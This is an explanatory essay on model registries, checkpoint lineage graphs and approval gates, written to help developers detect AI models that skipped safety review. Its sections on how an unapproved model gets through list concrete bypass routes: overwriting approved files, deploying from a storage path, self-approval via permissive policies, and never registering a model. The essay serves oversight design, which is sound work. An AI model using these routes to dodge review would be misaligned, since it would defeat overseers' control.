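# Model registries and checkpoint lineage as a basis for approving AI models

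## Checkpoints, registries, lineage and approval gates

A company that develops AI models makes far more of them than it releases. Each training run saves copies of the model, later runs start from those copies, and engineers convert the results into other formats for testing and serving to users. To keep track, developers maintain a model registry, a catalogue of named, numbered model versions with their status, owner and approvals. They also keep lineage records, which link each model to the data, code and earlier models that produced it.

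Engineers first kept these records to reproduce results and to deploy models without mistakes. A safety team can also use them to look for models that missed a required review. If the company requires a review before a model reaches staff or customers, the records should show which models had one, and a gap might reveal a model that nobody reviewed. That depends on what the records contain, who writes them, and when.

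### What a training run saves

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at one point in training, together with the files for loading it or resuming training. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the checkpoints used at ByteDance. They include the weights and the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, which are both copied from the graphics processors (GPUs). They also include the position in the training data, the state of the random number generator, the step count and the learning rate schedule, which are copied from ordinary memory. Resuming training exactly where it stopped requires all of this, but most of it isn't needed just to run the model.

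Large models do not fit on one GPU, so a checkpoint is usually a set of files, each holding a slice of the model. Loading it onto a different number of GPUs means slicing it again, which engineers call resharding. Over six months, Wan and colleagues counted 1,870 reshardings on ByteDance's platform to resume pretraining, 13,080 to move a model from one training stage to the next, and 19,844 to run evaluations, or about 190 a day in total. Under the company's older practice, each resharding was a separate job that downloaded the checkpoint, sliced it again and uploaded a new one, so the same weights could be stored as several sets of files. The figures count operations at one developer, across text, image and video models, and many of those operations must have involved the same model. Still, there are too many of these files for a review process to examine each one, and it should not try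 to.

### One released model, many ancestors

Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, shows how many training stages a model's lineage can include. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents each stage for the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. The team began with Apertus 1.0, which it had pretrained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and continued pretraining in three stages that added images and audio. Four more steps lengthened the input the model can handle from 8,192 to 262,144 tokens, each starting from the previous step's checkpoint. The team then fine-tuned the model on example conversations and again on long documents, used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally aligned it with the project's published charter.

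The released model has twelve direct ancestors, counting only the final checkpoint of each stage. On the team's own measure of agreement with the charter, the model scored 34.3% after reinforcement learning, 56.8% after the preference stage and 66.7% at the end, so a reviewer who tested the first of those checkpoints would have learned little about the last. The team also discarded its first attempt at the first stage and started again. The weights from that attempt may still exist, but they are not an ancestor of any released model.

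A checkpoint is a parent if another was trained, merged or converted from its weights, and a model can have several parents. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) ran one training stage of their 32-billion-parameter model twice in parallel and merged the results. They also ran each of the fine-tuning, preference and reinforcement-learning stages multiple times with different settings, so every checkpoint that advanced from those stages has siblings. A model can also draw on one from another developer. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model partly to imitate Mistral Large 3, another company's model. Mistral Large 3 is an input under the definition above because none of its weights passed into the new model, though some writers would call it a parent. A full record would name it in either case.

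Conversion can also change a model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory) produces a new file with different numerical behaviour, which people often still call by the old name. Changing the file format can alter behaviour too, though it should not. For a while, the Apertus team evaluated checkpoints that differed slightly from the ones it had trained, because the conversion silently dropped a setting that governs how the model handles position in a text. The converted checkpoints scored worse than the originals.

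A lineage graph is a directed graph linking each artifact (any stored product of development, such as a checkpoint, a dataset or a converted file) to the data, code, jobs and earlier checkpoints that produced it. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that current tools capture this graph only partially, and that nobody can fill in the gaps later by repeating the work. Small differences in the order of GPU operations add up over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure produce different weights. MLflow's *AI Model Registry Management Checklist for MLOps Engineers*, a guide from the makers of a widely used tool, says that a repeat run should match bit for bit if the random seed and software environment are fixed. That may be true of the fraud and customer-churn models the guide uses as examples. For large language models, Cesarano and Monperrus have the stronger case, and most of the information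 the developer didn't record at the time can't be recovered.

### Four record systems

Developers spread these facts over four kinds of system. One product often bundles several of them, which is a common source of confusion.

| System | What it holds | When an entry appears |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact store | The files themselves: weights, datasets, converted models | Whenever a job saves a file |
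| Experiment tracker | The settings and results of every training run | During the run |
| Metadata store | Facts about artifacts and jobs, including which job read or wrote which artifact | As each step of a pipeline starts and finishes |
| Model registry | Named, numbered versions with status, owner and approvals | After training, when a person or script registers a candidate |

MLflow's *Architecture Overview* describes a split largely by size, with weights and other large files in cheap bulk storage and the facts about each run in a database. That database does part of a metadata store's job, though a dedicated store does more. In TensorFlow's *ML Metadata*, the guide to a Google library, a training job first registers itself as running and records the dataset it is about to read. When it finishes, it records the model it wrote and marks itself complete. Because each job records its inputs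 and outputs, a query can trace any model back, job by job, to everything upstream.

Unlike the other three, the registry is selective. In MLflow's checklist, the tracker captures hundreds of runs, most of which never reach production, and the registry receives only candidates that have passed a quality check. Most checkpoints are therefore not in the registry. "Lineage" can also mean much less in a registry than in a lineage graph. Databricks' *MLflow Model Registry example* defines it as the experiment and run that produced the model, which is one step back. Tracing Apertus 1.5 back to its pretraining would take twelve such steps, and the trail would stop at the first run that had not logged its starting checkpoint.

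These tools grew out of the problem of keeping track of many models. *ModelDB* (Vartak, Subramanyam and colleagues, June 2016) reported interviews with data scientists who built hundreds of models before finding an acceptable one and had to remember the earlier ones. The ModelDB system logged each model automatically while the scientist worked. Vartak's 2017 *ModelDB* paper described a company that had lost a week re-creating an experiment nobody had documented. *ModelHub* (2016) had similar aims but paid more attention to storing many models compactly.

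Databricks, a data-software company, launched the open-source platform MLflow on 5 June 2018 because experiments were hard to track, results hard to reproduce and models hard to deploy, according to *Introducing MLflow* (Zaharia and Simeone, 2018). *Introducing the MLflow Model Registry* (Mewald, Zaharia and Simeone, 2019) announced the registry, which added approval to MLflow, on 17 October 2019. Users could mark a model version as in development, staging, production or archived, ask to move it to the next stage, and control who could approve the move. Custom tags followed in June 2020 for companies whose models have to pass an internal step such as legal review, according to Databricks' *MLflow Joins the Linux Foundation to Become the Open Standard* (2020). The more recent *Gypscie* (2026) combines data, metadata and monitoring information in a single graph that users can query for provenance.

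### Approval gates and four conditions

An approval gate is a step that blocks a model from a given use until a recorded decision allows it. MLflow's checklist distinguishes hard gates, which prevent deployment without approval, from soft gates, which log a warning and let the model through. Only hard gates meet the definition used here. The checklist also notes that a registry that only stores approvals after the fact leaves an audit trail but doesn't stop anyone from deploying a model. MLflow's *Shared Model Registry* similarly holds that a gate people can bypass is not really a gate. Both sources are vendor advice written for ordinary business models, but the point applies to any developer.

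Four conditions sound alike and mean different things:

- Unregistered: the model file exists and the registry has no entry for it. Example: a checkpoint from an abandoned learning-rate test, still sitting on a cluster disk.
- Unapproved: no recorded decision allows the model into a given use. Example: reviewers tested the model last week and turned it down.
- Unreviewed: somebody has put the model to a use that requires a review it has not had. Example: an engineer connects last night's checkpoint to the company's internal coding assistant.
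- Having a lineage gap: a link between a checkpoint and its declared origins is missing or unconfirmed. Example: an approved model in daily use whose registry entry leaves the parent field blank.

With few exceptions, a model can be unregistered, unreviewed or unapproved without being either of the other two. An abandoned checkpoint can be unregistered without counting as unreviewed, because nobody is using it for anything that requires a review. A rejected model has been reviewed but remains unapproved. A model can also be approved but unreviewed. MLflow's checklist lets low-risk models into staging automatically once their tests pass, so if somebody enters the wrong risk level, a model that needed human reviewers is approved without them. Each review also covers only a particular use. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use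 and another before release. A model that has passed only the first becomes unreviewed as soon as customers can reach it.

### From a hole in the record to a missing review

The proposal is to infer the third condition from the first or the fourth. A hard gate requires a registry entry, and a well-designed entry requires the training run and the parent checkpoint. Every model that went through the gate should therefore have a complete record. A model in use with an incomplete record probably bypassed the gate, and in that case probably nobody reviewed it. Both inferences need evidence, and the rest of the argument depends on how strong they are in practice.

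Nobody designed these tools to find models that escaped a review; that use came later. The ModelDB team did want to find models built on an incorrectly coded feature, and Google's guide suggests looking up every model trained on a bad dataset, but in both cases the searcher already knows the fault and looks among logged models. MLflow's checklist comes close when it warns of teams that deploy outside the registry to move faster. It proposes preventing such deployments by making the registry the only route to the serving machines, but it does not propose treating gaps in the records as evidence.

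The inference can go wrong in two ways. First, a model may have had a thorough review and still have a poor record. According to MLflow's *Backend Stores*, the tracker records the code version only for runs launched from an MLflow Project, the platform's packaging format. A team that starts training from its own script leaves the field empty, however carefully it has its models reviewed. The Apertus team had a worse gap, also without trying to avoid review. Its training text was scattered across personal directories with no single manifest (a file recording what an artifact is and what it was made from), so the launch scripts found only part of it, and the first run went ahead without the best English web text, the mathematics and the code. Many models on public hubs have no parent listed, and if developers' internal records are similarly incomplete, most alarms will be false.

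The opposite failure is an unreviewed model with a complete record. This can easily happen with automatic logging, which treats every run the same. Last night's checkpoint in the coding assistant may have a complete lineage because software recorded its data, code, settings and parent. A search for gaps in the records would miss it, but listing the models in use and checking whether each is approved for that use would catch it. Lineage is more useful when that check fails, either because the model has no registry entry or because the approval belongs to an ancestor and someone has to establish that the model in use descends from it.

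## How a registry stores a model version and its approval

To check whether a model in use has been approved, someone has to find its entry in the registry. The entry needs to identify the version's weights and record a reviewer's decision about them. Current registries typically store the location of the weights and record the decision as a word in a database row.

### From registration to deployment

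Suppose a team has fine-tuned a checkpoint for its company's internal coding assistant, and the company uses SageMaker, the machine-learning platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Large AI developers may well have their own systems, but they face the same design choices.

The team first registers the checkpoint as a new version in a group, SageMaker's term for the successive versions of one model. *CreateModelPackage*, AWS's reference page for the registration call, lists the group name as required for a versioned model and everything else as optional, including the location of the weights, the evaluation results and the approval status. SageMaker then assigns the version a number, such as 7. *Governed Model Promotion on SageMaker*, a practitioner's guide, describes that number as immutable, though the files it refers to may still change.

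The entry should also link version 7 to the training run that produced it. SageMaker has optional fields for the code repository, the commit and whatever generated the model. These fields accept any text, according to AWS's command-line guide, *create-model-package*. Another optional field identifies the base model by its name and version in a hub, a catalogue of shared models, so it has no obvious place for an internal checkpoint that isn't in a hub.

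SageMaker can collect some of this history itself. AWS's *SageMaker Model Registry now supports model lineage to improve model governance* (13 November 2024) announced that registering a model would start lineage tracking, covering datasets, training jobs and the services that run the model. *How to Use SageMaker Lineage Tracking to Answer Audits*, from the same blog as the promotion guide, explains that tracking is automatic for jobs run on SageMaker, but links to upstream data, code and approvals need explicit calls. If the team trained its checkpoint on a different cluster, it would have to add the training history by hand. AWS's *Lineage Tracking Entities* suggests a use for each type of link but places no restrictions on them, so a link added by hand can be wrong.

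Version 7 now needs a decision. SageMaker has three approval statuses: pending, approved and rejected. A version from a SageMaker pipeline starts as pending by default, which serves as the request for approval. However, the team's script can set the status to approved in the registration call, without anyone having to make a decision.

Automatic checks usually come next. The team can have SageMaker run test jobs on the new version or turn that validation off. According to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*, a pipeline can also evaluate the version and set its status from the result. "Approved" may therefore mean only that a test score was high enough.

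A reviewer who decides by hand picks the new status from a menu, or sends a request containing the version's identifier and the word "Approved". One version of SageMaker's interface has an optional comment box. MLflow's checklist includes the approver's identity and role, the decision, the reason for it, and a link to evidence such as a test run. Without that link, a later reader can see that version 7 was approved but not which results the reviewer saw.

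Changing a version's approval status sends an event. AWS notes that the event leads to deployment only if the company has set up a rule for that, and AWS's project templates include one. With those templates, approving a pending or rejected version deploys it. Rejecting an approved version also causes a deployment, because SageMaker goes back to the latest version that is still approved. If the reviewer withdraws approval from version 7, version 6 could go live again based on a review that is many months old.

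### Permission to approve

A single status can't record that version 7 has passed review for staff use but not for public release. AWS addressed this by adding custom stages, each with its own approval status (*Amazon SageMaker Model Registry now supports defining machine learning model lifecycle stages*, 2024). A company could define one stage for staff use and another for public release. According to AWS's *Staging Construct for your Model Lifecycle*, administrators can decide which roles may move a version between stages, and SageMaker keeps a history of the changes.

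AWS's *Set up Staging Construct Examples* shows how to let data scientists approve a version for development, quality assurance staff approve it for testing, and lead engineers approve it for production. The testing stage is named "QA" in the text but "Staging" in the example policies, which matters because SageMaker compares these names exactly.

The stage status is also separate from the original approval status, and AWS's rule that a version must be approved before deployment refers to the original. An administrator has to restrict who can set each one. Otherwise, an engineer who can't approve a version for the production stage might still be able to set the status that deploys it.

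SageMaker lets administrators stop people from registering a model version as already approved. According to AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SageMaker*, permission to register a version can depend on the status the caller tries to give it, so a company can let engineers register only pending versions. But the sample policy in AWS's *Deploy a Model from the Registry with Python* lets a second AWS account update models in the registry as well as deploy them. A company that copies this policy may be letting the people who deploy a model approve it too.

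### MLflow, Kubeflow and Comet

MLflow has moved from its original stages, such as staging and production, to aliases and tags. An alias is a name, such as "champion", that points to one version until somebody moves it to another. A tag is a free-form label. MLflow's documentation suggests using one called "validation_status" and setting it to "approved" once a version is cleared for deployment. The old stage commands still work, according to ZenML, whose pipeline software connects to MLflow and translates stages into aliases.

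Aliases and tags are independent. If the coding assistant's servers load whichever version has the "champion" alias, anyone who can move that alias can put version 8 into service while it is still tagged "pending". Open-source MLflow has no built-in approval step to prevent this, and its documentation describes role-based permissions only for managed services such as Databricks. Databricks still offers the stage-change requests that came with the 2019 registry. Its *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* describes a newer, alias-based system in which administrators can give some users read-only access to production models.

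To register a model version, MLflow requires only a model name and, according to its *Model Registry Workflows*, a model that it has already logged. Unity Catalog also requires a signature, which describes the inputs and outputs the model expects. MLflow's own checklist lists twelve compulsory fields, including an owner, a dataset fingerprint and the commit of the training code. MLflow recommends that the registration call reject incomplete entries, but companies have to build this check themselves, for example by routing registrations through their own script and blocking direct access.

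Early releases of MLflow stored little more than a name, a stage, a description and the training run for each model version. The record in MLflow 3 also includes aliases, metrics, parameters, the state of a deployment job and a model ID. The model ID matters most for lineage, because one run can save dozens of checkpoints and the run's ID doesn't show which of them became a given version.

Kubeflow, an open-source toolkit for running machine learning on clusters, has a registry, still in alpha, that indexes models already stored elsewhere. To import a model from Hugging Face, a public model hub, a user supplies the repository, the file's path, a version and the file format. Model Registry's *API Reference* notes that Kubeflow does not download the model. By default, the entry refers to the repository's main branch, which its owner can later change.

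Kubeflow's Model Registry has no approved status for model versions. Its *Source code for mr_openapi.models.model_version_state* allows a version to be live or archived, and "live" means only that the version exists. But Kubeflow's *Overview* says the engineer who deploys a model should verify its approval first. The team must therefore keep the approval in a field of its own, and the engineer must remember to check it. This is not a gate in the sense used here, because an engineer who forgets can still deploy the model.

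Comet, a commercial experiment tracker with a registry, separates the roles more clearly. According to Comet's *Manage a registered model* (2025), ordinary workspace members have to request a change of status and cannot approve their own requests. Workspace owners approve or reject these requests, and can also change a status directly without review.

| System | Where approval is stored | Who may change it | How it leads to deployment |
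|---|---|---|---|
| SageMaker | An approval status and a separate stage status | Roles that an administrator allows | An event starts deployment if the company has set up a rule |
| MLflow | A tag, by convention | Anyone with write access; Databricks adds finer permissions | Servers load the version an alias points to |
| Kubeflow | No built-in field | Whoever maintains the team's own field | An engineer looks it up |
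| Comet | A status on the version | Workspace owners, directly or at a member's request | An automatic message to another program can start it |

SageMaker, MLflow and Kubeflow store the approval in a database row that points to the model's files. None of the four approval procedures includes a lineage check. AWS's *View model lineage details in Studio* describes a diagram of the datasets, jobs and approvals connected to a version. Reviewers can consult this diagram, but they can approve a version just as easily when it is empty.

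### The gate as pseudocode

A stricter gate would tie the approval to the files themselves, using a content hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, which changes if any byte changes). It would also check the lineage fields before anyone could approve:

A registry approves a model version for a specific use. It saves the approval only if the reviewer may approve models for that use and did not submit the version. It also checks that the version's training run and parent checkpoint are filled in, and that the tests for that use passed on files matching the version's hash. The saved decision contains the hash, the use, the reviewer, the evidence and the status "approved".

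deploy(files, use):
    h = content_hash(files)
    d = latest decision for (h, use)
    if d is missing or d is not "approved":
        stop and report
    serve those same files
```

The row-based version that SageMaker's documentation describes is shorter:

```
deploy(version):
    if version.status is "Approved":
        serve whatever is at version.path
```

The stricter gate's lineage check confirms only that somebody filled in the fields, so a model can pass with the wrong parent listed. A model trained from scratch has no parent, so the form needs a "none" option that is distinct from a blank field. After the check passes, the server has to load the copy that the gate examined, because somebody could replace the original before a second download. The gate runs only at deployment, so if a reviewer later rejects a running model, a separate process has to take it down, as AWS's templates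 do when they redeploy an earlier version.

### How an unapproved model gets through

**The file changes after approval.** Suppose reviewers approve version 7 on Tuesday, and on Wednesday a training job that is still running saves a later checkpoint to the same path. The registry still lists version 7 as approved. SageMaker can store an ETag, an identifier that AWS's storage service gives to a file's contents, but the field is optional and AWS's *ModelPackageContainerDefinition* doesn't mention comparing it at deployment. The registry has a field for the SHA-256 hash of each evaluation report but none for the hash of the weights, so a company could find it easier to prove that it still has the right report than the right model.

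If a registry entry points to a folder-like prefix, SageMaker deploys every file under it, so adding a file could change the model without overwriting anything. AWS's *UpdateModelPackage* can also change the entry itself, because it accepts new file locations in the same call that changes an approval status.

In *Digest mismatch error when trying to download model artifact from S3*, a user of Weights & Biases, another experiment tracker with a registry, described a SageMaker job that continuously copied checkpoints to cloud storage. After training, the user created an entry in Weights & Biases that pointed to that storage. A later download failed because the file no longer matched its recorded fingerprint. The user guessed that SageMaker had uploaded the final model after the entry was made. A system that stored only the path would have delivered the new file without reporting the change.

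Write-once storage can also prevent this, because a path always leads to the same bytes. MLflow's checklist recommends enforcing it in the storage system, because a rule that depends on engineers' habits will eventually fail. Write-once storage would make a row-based approval much safer, as long as nobody can edit the path in the row.

**Deployment can bypass the registry.** SageMaker can deploy a model from a registry entry or directly from a storage path, and AWS's *ContainerDefinition* makes the registry entry's name optional. An engineer who supplies the path to a checkpoint can start a service without SageMaker checking its approval status.

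AWS lets administrators restrict the permission to create a deployable model by conditions such as network settings, but not by approval status. Administrators can instead reserve that permission for an automated pipeline that checks the registry first, and limit which models a new service may use. Together, these restrictions stop anyone from deploying an unapproved model in SageMaker, but the company has to set them up and maintain them. They don't cover a server that an engineer starts on a research cluster outside SageMaker.

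**The model was never submitted.** The registry has no entry, pending request or event for the model, so nothing about it appears in the reviewers' queue. The stricter gate would refuse to deploy it because no decision matches its hash, so it could reach users only by bypassing the gate. But many uses have no deployment step. A researcher can load a checkpoint from disk and run it as an agent on the company's code without triggering a gate on the serving system.

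A model that nobody registered may still leave a trace, since SageMaker and MLflow both keep records of models that a script logged. Prowler, a security scanner, uses a cruder check. It treats an empty SageMaker registry, or one with no approved versions, as evidence that models are going into use without review. That could be a false alarm at a company that deploys nothing through SageMaker. The check is also easy to satisfy, since a company that submitted one model and skipped fifty would not have an empty registry. Finding the skipped models requires a list from a source other than the registry.

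## How a lineage graph is recorded

If reviewers approved one checkpoint and staff are using a later one, somebody has to show how the first led to the second. A lineage graph can show this, but only if people or software recorded each step between them.

### Artifacts, jobs and edges

A lineage graph has two kinds of node. Artifact nodes are stored things, such as checkpoints and datasets. Job nodes are the processes that read and write them, such as training runs, merges and conversions. A "used" edge links a job to an artifact it read, and a "generated" edge links an artifact to the job that wrote it. Both kinds of edge point back in time, so following them from a model leads to everything on record that went into it.

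In this small example, a team fine-tunes a base model on conversations that another model wrote:

```
chat-step-2000    generated by   finetune-12
finetune-12       used           base-step-90000   (starting weights)
finetune-12       used           chat-data-v3      (training data)
chat-data-v3      generated by   write-4
write-4           used           helper-v2         (writer)
```

In symbols, the graph is G = (A ∪ J, U ∪ W), where A is the set of artifacts and J is the set of jobs. U contains the used edges, which are pairs (j, a), and W contains the generated edges, which are pairs (a, j). An artifact's ancestors are all the artifacts reachable from it. Its parents are only those ancestors whose weights the job that generated it trained from, merged or converted. In the example, "base-step-90000" is a parent of the chat model, while "helper-v2" is only an ancestor. The graph has no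 cycles because a job cannot read a file that does not exist yet.

A query can easily find missing generated edges by listing every checkpoint that has no job recorded as producing it. Missing used edges are harder to find. If "finetune-12" had not recorded its starting weights, the graph would show a run that read a dataset and wrote a model, just as it would for training from scratch. The developer therefore has to decide in advance what each type of job must read, so that a fine-tuning job with no starting weights counts as an error. A checkpoint downloaded from elsewhere must be labeled as such.

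Cesarano and Monperrus use a simpler graph in which the nodes are artifacts and the edges are the transformations between them. This works for a chain of training stages, but a merge of three checkpoints becomes three separate edges, and nothing shows that one job combined them. A job node links the three checkpoints and can store the job's settings.

### PROV and ML Metadata

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for these graphs, called PROV, on 30 April 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines an entity as a thing "with some fixed aspects" and an activity as something that happens over time and acts on entities. An agent is a person or thing that bears responsibility for an entity or activity. Google's ML Metadata library has a similar structure but uses different names.

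| Lineage graph | PROV | ML Metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | Entity | Artifact |
| Job | Activity | Execution |
| "Used" edge | Usage | Input event |
| "Generated" edge | Generation | Output event |
| Responsible person or team | Agent | A context, such as "owner" |
| Project or experiment | No core type | A context |

PROV and ML Metadata both use the terms "attribution" and "association", but with different meanings. In PROV, an attribution links an entity to an agent, and an association links an activity to an agent. In ML Metadata, both link an item to a context, which may be only an experiment's name. Software that converts between the two formats by matching these terms could list an experiment as the party responsible for a model.

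The "fixed aspects" in PROV's definition matter for checkpoints because the files at a path can change, including after an approval. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) treats a web page and each of its versions as separate entities, and links each version to the page. A developer can record a path and each set of weights saved there in the same way. In the primer, a backup copy in another directory is an "alternate" of the original.

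A process can read a file without the file affecting its output. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a colour and never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. In PROV, usage and generation are necessary for a derivation but not sufficient, and whoever writes the record decides whether there was one. Similarly, a training run might read a test set only to plot its progress. A graph built from file reads alone would list that test set as an ancestor of the model. For a safety review, an extra ancestor is a better error than a missing one, because a reviewer can dismiss the extra one but may never discover the omission.

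In PROV, a role describes the function an entity had in an activity, such as "document to be edited". The standard defines no particular roles, so the developer has to write its own list, such as starting weights, teacher, training data and test data.

Timing also affects ancestry. Gil and Miles note that an activity can generate entities and start using new ones while it is under way. A training run, for example, generates an entity each time it saves a checkpoint. If engineers add a dataset at step 50,000, the checkpoint from step 40,000 does not descend from it, because under PROV's definition of usage an entity cannot affect an activity before the activity begins to use it. Without times or step numbers on the edges, every checkpoint in the run appears to descend from every dataset the run used.

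ML Metadata stores whatever inputs and outputs the code declares. In the worked example from TensorFlow's guide, the dataset entry holds a path, a day and a split (which portion of the data it is), but no content hash. The example also records no parent checkpoint, so a team that copied it for fine-tuning would need to add one as a second input. A pipeline can use the recorded edges to check whether a job has already run on the same inputs and, if so, reuse the result. Google researchers have also used records of this kind to study 3,000 of the company's production pipelines.

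### What each relation has to record

The record of every job needs a code version, a start time, an owner and a hash for each output. What else it needs depends on how the new artifact relates to the old ones.

| Relation | What happens | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training | A run carries on from a saved checkpoint | The parent and its step; whether the optimizer state carried over; the data and the position in it |
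| Fine-tuning | A run adapts the parent with narrower data or a reward | The parent; the dataset version; the training objective; any model that scored the answers |
| Adapter | A run trains a small file of extra weights and leaves the base model unchanged | The exact base model; each pairing of base and adapter in use |
| Merge | Software combines the weights of several checkpoints | Every parent; its share of the mix; the merging method |
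| Distillation | A student model learns to imitate a teacher | The student's starting weights; the teacher; which of its outputs the student imitated |
| Format conversion | Software rewrites a model in another file format or precision | The source checkpoint; the tool and its version; the target precision; all settings |
| Model-written data | A model writes text on which another model later trains | The writer's exact version; the prompts and sampling settings; the filters |

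Adapters complicate the graph because people run an adapter and a base model together, so neither file alone is the model they use. Three base models and twenty adapters are 23 files, but they make 60 models if every adapter fits all three bases. Cesarano and Monperrus list the link between adapter and base among the dependencies that current tools neither track nor enforce. The graph should have a node for each pairing that somebody runs, so that a reviewer's decision about that pairing can be recorded there.

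The distinction between distillation and training on model-written data depends partly on whether the teacher's answers are stored first. If the teacher runs alongside the student, the graph links the teacher directly to the training job. If the answers go into a file first, the teacher is two steps further back, behind the dataset and the job that wrote it. The influence on the student may be identical, so a search for every model influenced by a teacher has to follow both routes.

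Developers can keep detailed records of model-written data without recording which model wrote it. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by the AI Training Platform Team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes a pipeline for producing training text about operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. A program generates a numerical problem, a language model turns it into a business story, and a language model then works back from the story to a formula and code. An independent solver checks the answer. For each document, the team records the generating program, the scenario settings, the prompt revision and whether the document passed its checks, but the list does not include the language model that wrote the text. If that model later turned out to be faulty, the team would need some other record to find the documents it had written.

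The table omits one common relation, "is a version of", because software cannot observe it. *Gypscie*, the artifact-management system, records provenance automatically but relies on users to declare that one artifact is a version of another. This is sensible, because "version 8 of the coding assistant" may have been trained from scratch and share no weights with version 7. Consecutive version numbers are therefore not evidence that one model descends from the other.

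### Why the graph is more than a tree

In a tree, every model has one parent and one path back to the start. Many registries provide a single field for the base model, which works only if the lineage is a tree. A merged model has more than one parent, so the engineer has to choose which one to record and leave out the rest.

When one model writes training data for another, the lineage graph gains a path between them even if they share no weights. A model can also be connected to its descendant through both weights and data. *SLAI T-Rex*, for example, describes fine-tuning data made by self-distillation, in which a model helps write the examples for its own further training. Removing one of these paths leaves the ancestor's influence through the other.

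The number of paths between two checkpoints can grow exponentially. Suppose a team trains two siblings from a checkpoint, merges them, and repeats the process from the merged model. After n rounds there are 3n + 1 checkpoints and 2ⁿ paths from the newest to the oldest. Ten rounds give 31 checkpoints and 1,024 paths. A search that marks visited checkpoints only has to process each one once, but a report that lists every path would be useless to a reviewer.

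Names can also create false cycles. A team might use its coding assistant to write training data for the next coding assistant. If the graph identifies both as "coding-assistant", the assistant appears to be its own ancestor. Identifying each model by its exact version or hash removes the loop.

Cesarano and Monperrus add that AI lineage crosses organizations. They argue that SLSA and in-toto, two frameworks for signed records of how software was built, cannot represent such graphs. This seems too strong a claim about multiple parents, since a SLSA record can list several inputs. Tracing lineage across organizations is a more serious problem, because no format can supply facts that another developer has kept private.

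Olmo 3, the open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has a nearly complete public lineage record that includes all of these complications. Ettinger and colleagues published the training data, the code, the checkpoints from each stage and the final weights. An outsider can therefore download the ancestors of the merged 32-billion-parameter model and see which data each stage used. For preference training, the team paired answers from a large Qwen 3 model, made by Alibaba, with worse answers from a small one. Both Qwen models are therefore ancestors of Olmo 3 through the data. Alibaba published their weights but not their training data, so outsiders can't trace this branch of the graph any further.

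Even with everything published, a reader has to assemble much of the Olmo 3 graph from a paper, configuration files and repository names. A public release also concentrates on the checkpoints that led to the final models. An internal graph needs to include the others too, because an engineer can use a checkpoint from an abandoned branch just as easily.

### Five ways to capture an edge

The most direct way to record a lineage graph is for the researcher to add a line of code for each fact. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) presents yProv4ML, a library whose logging calls resemble MLflow's but write a PROV graph. The code can be short. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026), one call opens the run, two record the training and test data, and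 one closes the run and draws the graph. Vonderhaar and colleagues chose yProv4ML because common trackers handle dataset versions and settings but not less standard facts, such as how the data was cleaned.

This method misses anything the researcher forgot to log. It can also reverse an edge, because yProv4ML treats a logged item as an output unless the researcher marks it as an input. If the researcher logs the parent checkpoint without marking it, the graph shows the checkpoint as an output of the fine-tuning run.

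With **automatic logging**, the training library records settings and files without manual entry. This is more consistent than relying on memory, but it captures only what passes through the library. Padovani and colleagues warn that researchers often cannot reconstruct the improvised steps they used to prepare a dataset, or the commands they typed to set up a machine. The team plans to save console commands, and possibly the difference between the code that ran and the last version committed to Git. Without that difference, a logger can record the correct commit but miss edits made to the code before the run.

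File size is a lesser problem. One yProv4ML file took up 39.82 MB, and moving its measurements into a compact numerical format cut the total to 2.74 MB or less. Most of the original file was therefore readings, such as loss and power use, stored as text. The lineage edges take up very little space, so a developer that deletes old metrics to save money has no reason to delete the lineage too.

The pipeline system that launches each job can record its lineage, because it passes the job its inputs and sets where the outputs should go. Researchers need to do very little, and they cannot easily forget to record a job. But the system tracks each job from the outside. Slides hosted by Databricks (2022) show a version of Kubeflow's pipelines in which a separate program monitors each step and adds its metadata "if completed". If a training job crashes after saving forty checkpoints, those files may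 therefore have no lineage record. The system also doesn't record jobs that engineers start outside the pipeline.

Lineage systems differ in how much detail they record. Heredia, López García and colleagues (2025), in *AI4EOSC*, contrast yProv, the wider system around yProv4ML, with their own platform for European researchers. yProv adds recording code to the pipeline to capture fine detail, which suits an organization that controls the whole pipeline. AI4EOSC collects only the facts that existing components already expose, so it is much easier to adopt across many independently run systems but cannot record anything those components don't report. An AI developer has less reason to accept that limit because it controls its own training code.

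Lineage can be inferred by matching file paths. If one run saved to a folder and another loaded from the same folder, the second probably continued from the first. This method needs only the two runs' configuration files and works on old runs too. It fails when somebody moves or copies the checkpoint before loading it, and it gives a wrong answer when two runs have saved to the same folder at different times.

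If nobody recorded an edge in the lineage graph, a person or program can search the training logs for it, because training scripts often print the name of the checkpoint they load. But the logs may be gone, and the wording varies from script to script. A more orderly method starts from existing databases. Padovani and colleagues cite MLflow2PROV, which combines MLflow's records with Git repositories to build a PROV graph. It can connect facts that the two systems hold separately, but it can't recover a fact that neither stored.

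Restarts show the differences most clearly. Suppose a fine-tuning run crashes at step 6,000. The engineer fixes a bug in the data filter, doesn't commit the change, and restarts from the checkpoint saved at step 5,500. The correct graph has two jobs with different code and different data, and the second job uses a checkpoint from the first. Each method would probably record something else:

| Method | Likely record of the restart |
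|---|---|
| Researcher's calls | Two unconnected runs, unless the engineer also logs the step-5,500 checkpoint as an input |
| Automatic logging | One continued run or two separate ones, depending on the tool's settings, with the old filter code |
| Pipeline system | A single step with a single output, if the restart happened inside the step |
| Path matching | A run that loads from its own output folder and appears to be its own parent |
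| Logs | The restart and the loaded checkpoint, if the script printed them and the logs survive |

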